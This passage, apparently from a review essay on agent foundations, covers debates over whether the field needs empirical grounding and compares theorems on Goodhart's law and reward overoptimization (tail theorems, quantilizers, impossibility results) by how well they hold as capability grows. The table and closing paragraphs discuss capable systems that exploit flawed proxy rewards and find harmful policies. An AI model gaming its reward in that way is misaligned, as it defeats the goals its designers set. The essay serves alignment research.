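Wentworth's search for exact definitions belongs to agent foundations, a research programme that tries to describe agents, goals and optimization mathematically. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) described the field as not really mathematics and not really science. Altair compared it with computer science, where researchers could make progress on important questions without checking results against the physical world once they had a good definition of computation. However, Altair doubted that Archimedes could have worked out the theory of computation by thought alone, so experience helped people find the definition.

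A critic in the discussion of that post argued that language models did not fit the assumptions of earlier work, which had treated an AI's way of making decisions as separate from its knowledge of the world, simple enough for people to understand, and likely to approach an ideal theory as the AI improved. In a language model, one network mixes knowledge and decision-making, and larger networks are harder to understand. The critic asked for predictions about existing systems. Altair replied that he was trying to build a theory that could make such predictions, and that most research in the field did not reason from idealized superintelligence.

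In another discussion, *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a defender of theory argued that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, and that meaningful experiments would probably be impossible afterwards too. This is a good reason to do theoretical work, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two theories that disagree about superintelligence. If the theories also disagree about current systems, experiments can provide some evidence, as with the rival predictions about GPT-4.

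In June 2026 a LessWrong post went further and argued that it is meaningless to say agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. According to the post, if a general theory of agency is possible, it needs no more evidence than the theory of computation does, and if it is impossible, the evidence should go to some other subject. A commenter objected that a theory meant to solve alignment must at least describe present examples of the problem. The post had already allowed that experiments could help people decide which parts of the theory were worth pursuing, but counted this as work outside the field.

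The work on Goodhart's law suggests that the disagreement is mostly about where the field ends. Kwa and colleagues proved their theorem on heavy tails without data, and no measurement could refute it. But whether it applies to a particular reward model depends on that model's errors, which they had to run an algorithm to measure. Anyone who wants to use the theorem needs that measurement, whichever field it belongs to.

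### The three senses applied

The results about the most capable systems depend on capability, because their proofs assume an agent that optimizes fully. They describe only the most capable end of the scale.

| Result | Does the proof avoid assumptions about capability? | Is it true of systems at every level? | Does it stay useful as capability grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail theorems | Yes | Only while abler systems do not change the errors | Less so, because nobody can sample options that only a future system could produce |
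| Skalse and colleagues' impossibility theorem | Yes | Yes, if the set of policies is rich enough | Only as a warning, since it does not identify the harmful policies a system will find |
| Taylor's quantilizer bound | Yes | Yes, for one choice from a trusted distribution | It still limits harm, but gives up much of what the added capability could achieve |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem | No, it assumes full optimization | No | Its advice works only while people can keep up with the system |
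| Marklund and colleagues' information requirement | No, it assumes a perfect maximizer | No | It warns of danger but gives no safe level of optimization |
| Cross and colleagues' theorems | No, they describe the limit of optimizing power | No | They warn against relying on tests alone |
| Gao and colleagues' curves | No, they come from particular models | Unknown | They need new measurements for new kinds of system |

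The quantilizer shows why the third standard is hard to meet. Its bound would hold even if a superintelligence ranked the options. But suppose people would think of a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts. To find the cure reliably, the designer would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow an equally rare harm to become certain.

Two narrower results come closer to meeting all three standards. Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus leaves the best policies unchanged for any agent that stays within the modelled environment. If a channel's output has zero mutual information with a secret, no adversary of any ability can learn the secret through that channel. Each result remains useful against a more capable system because it guarantees one specific thing and leaves the rest of V to other methods.
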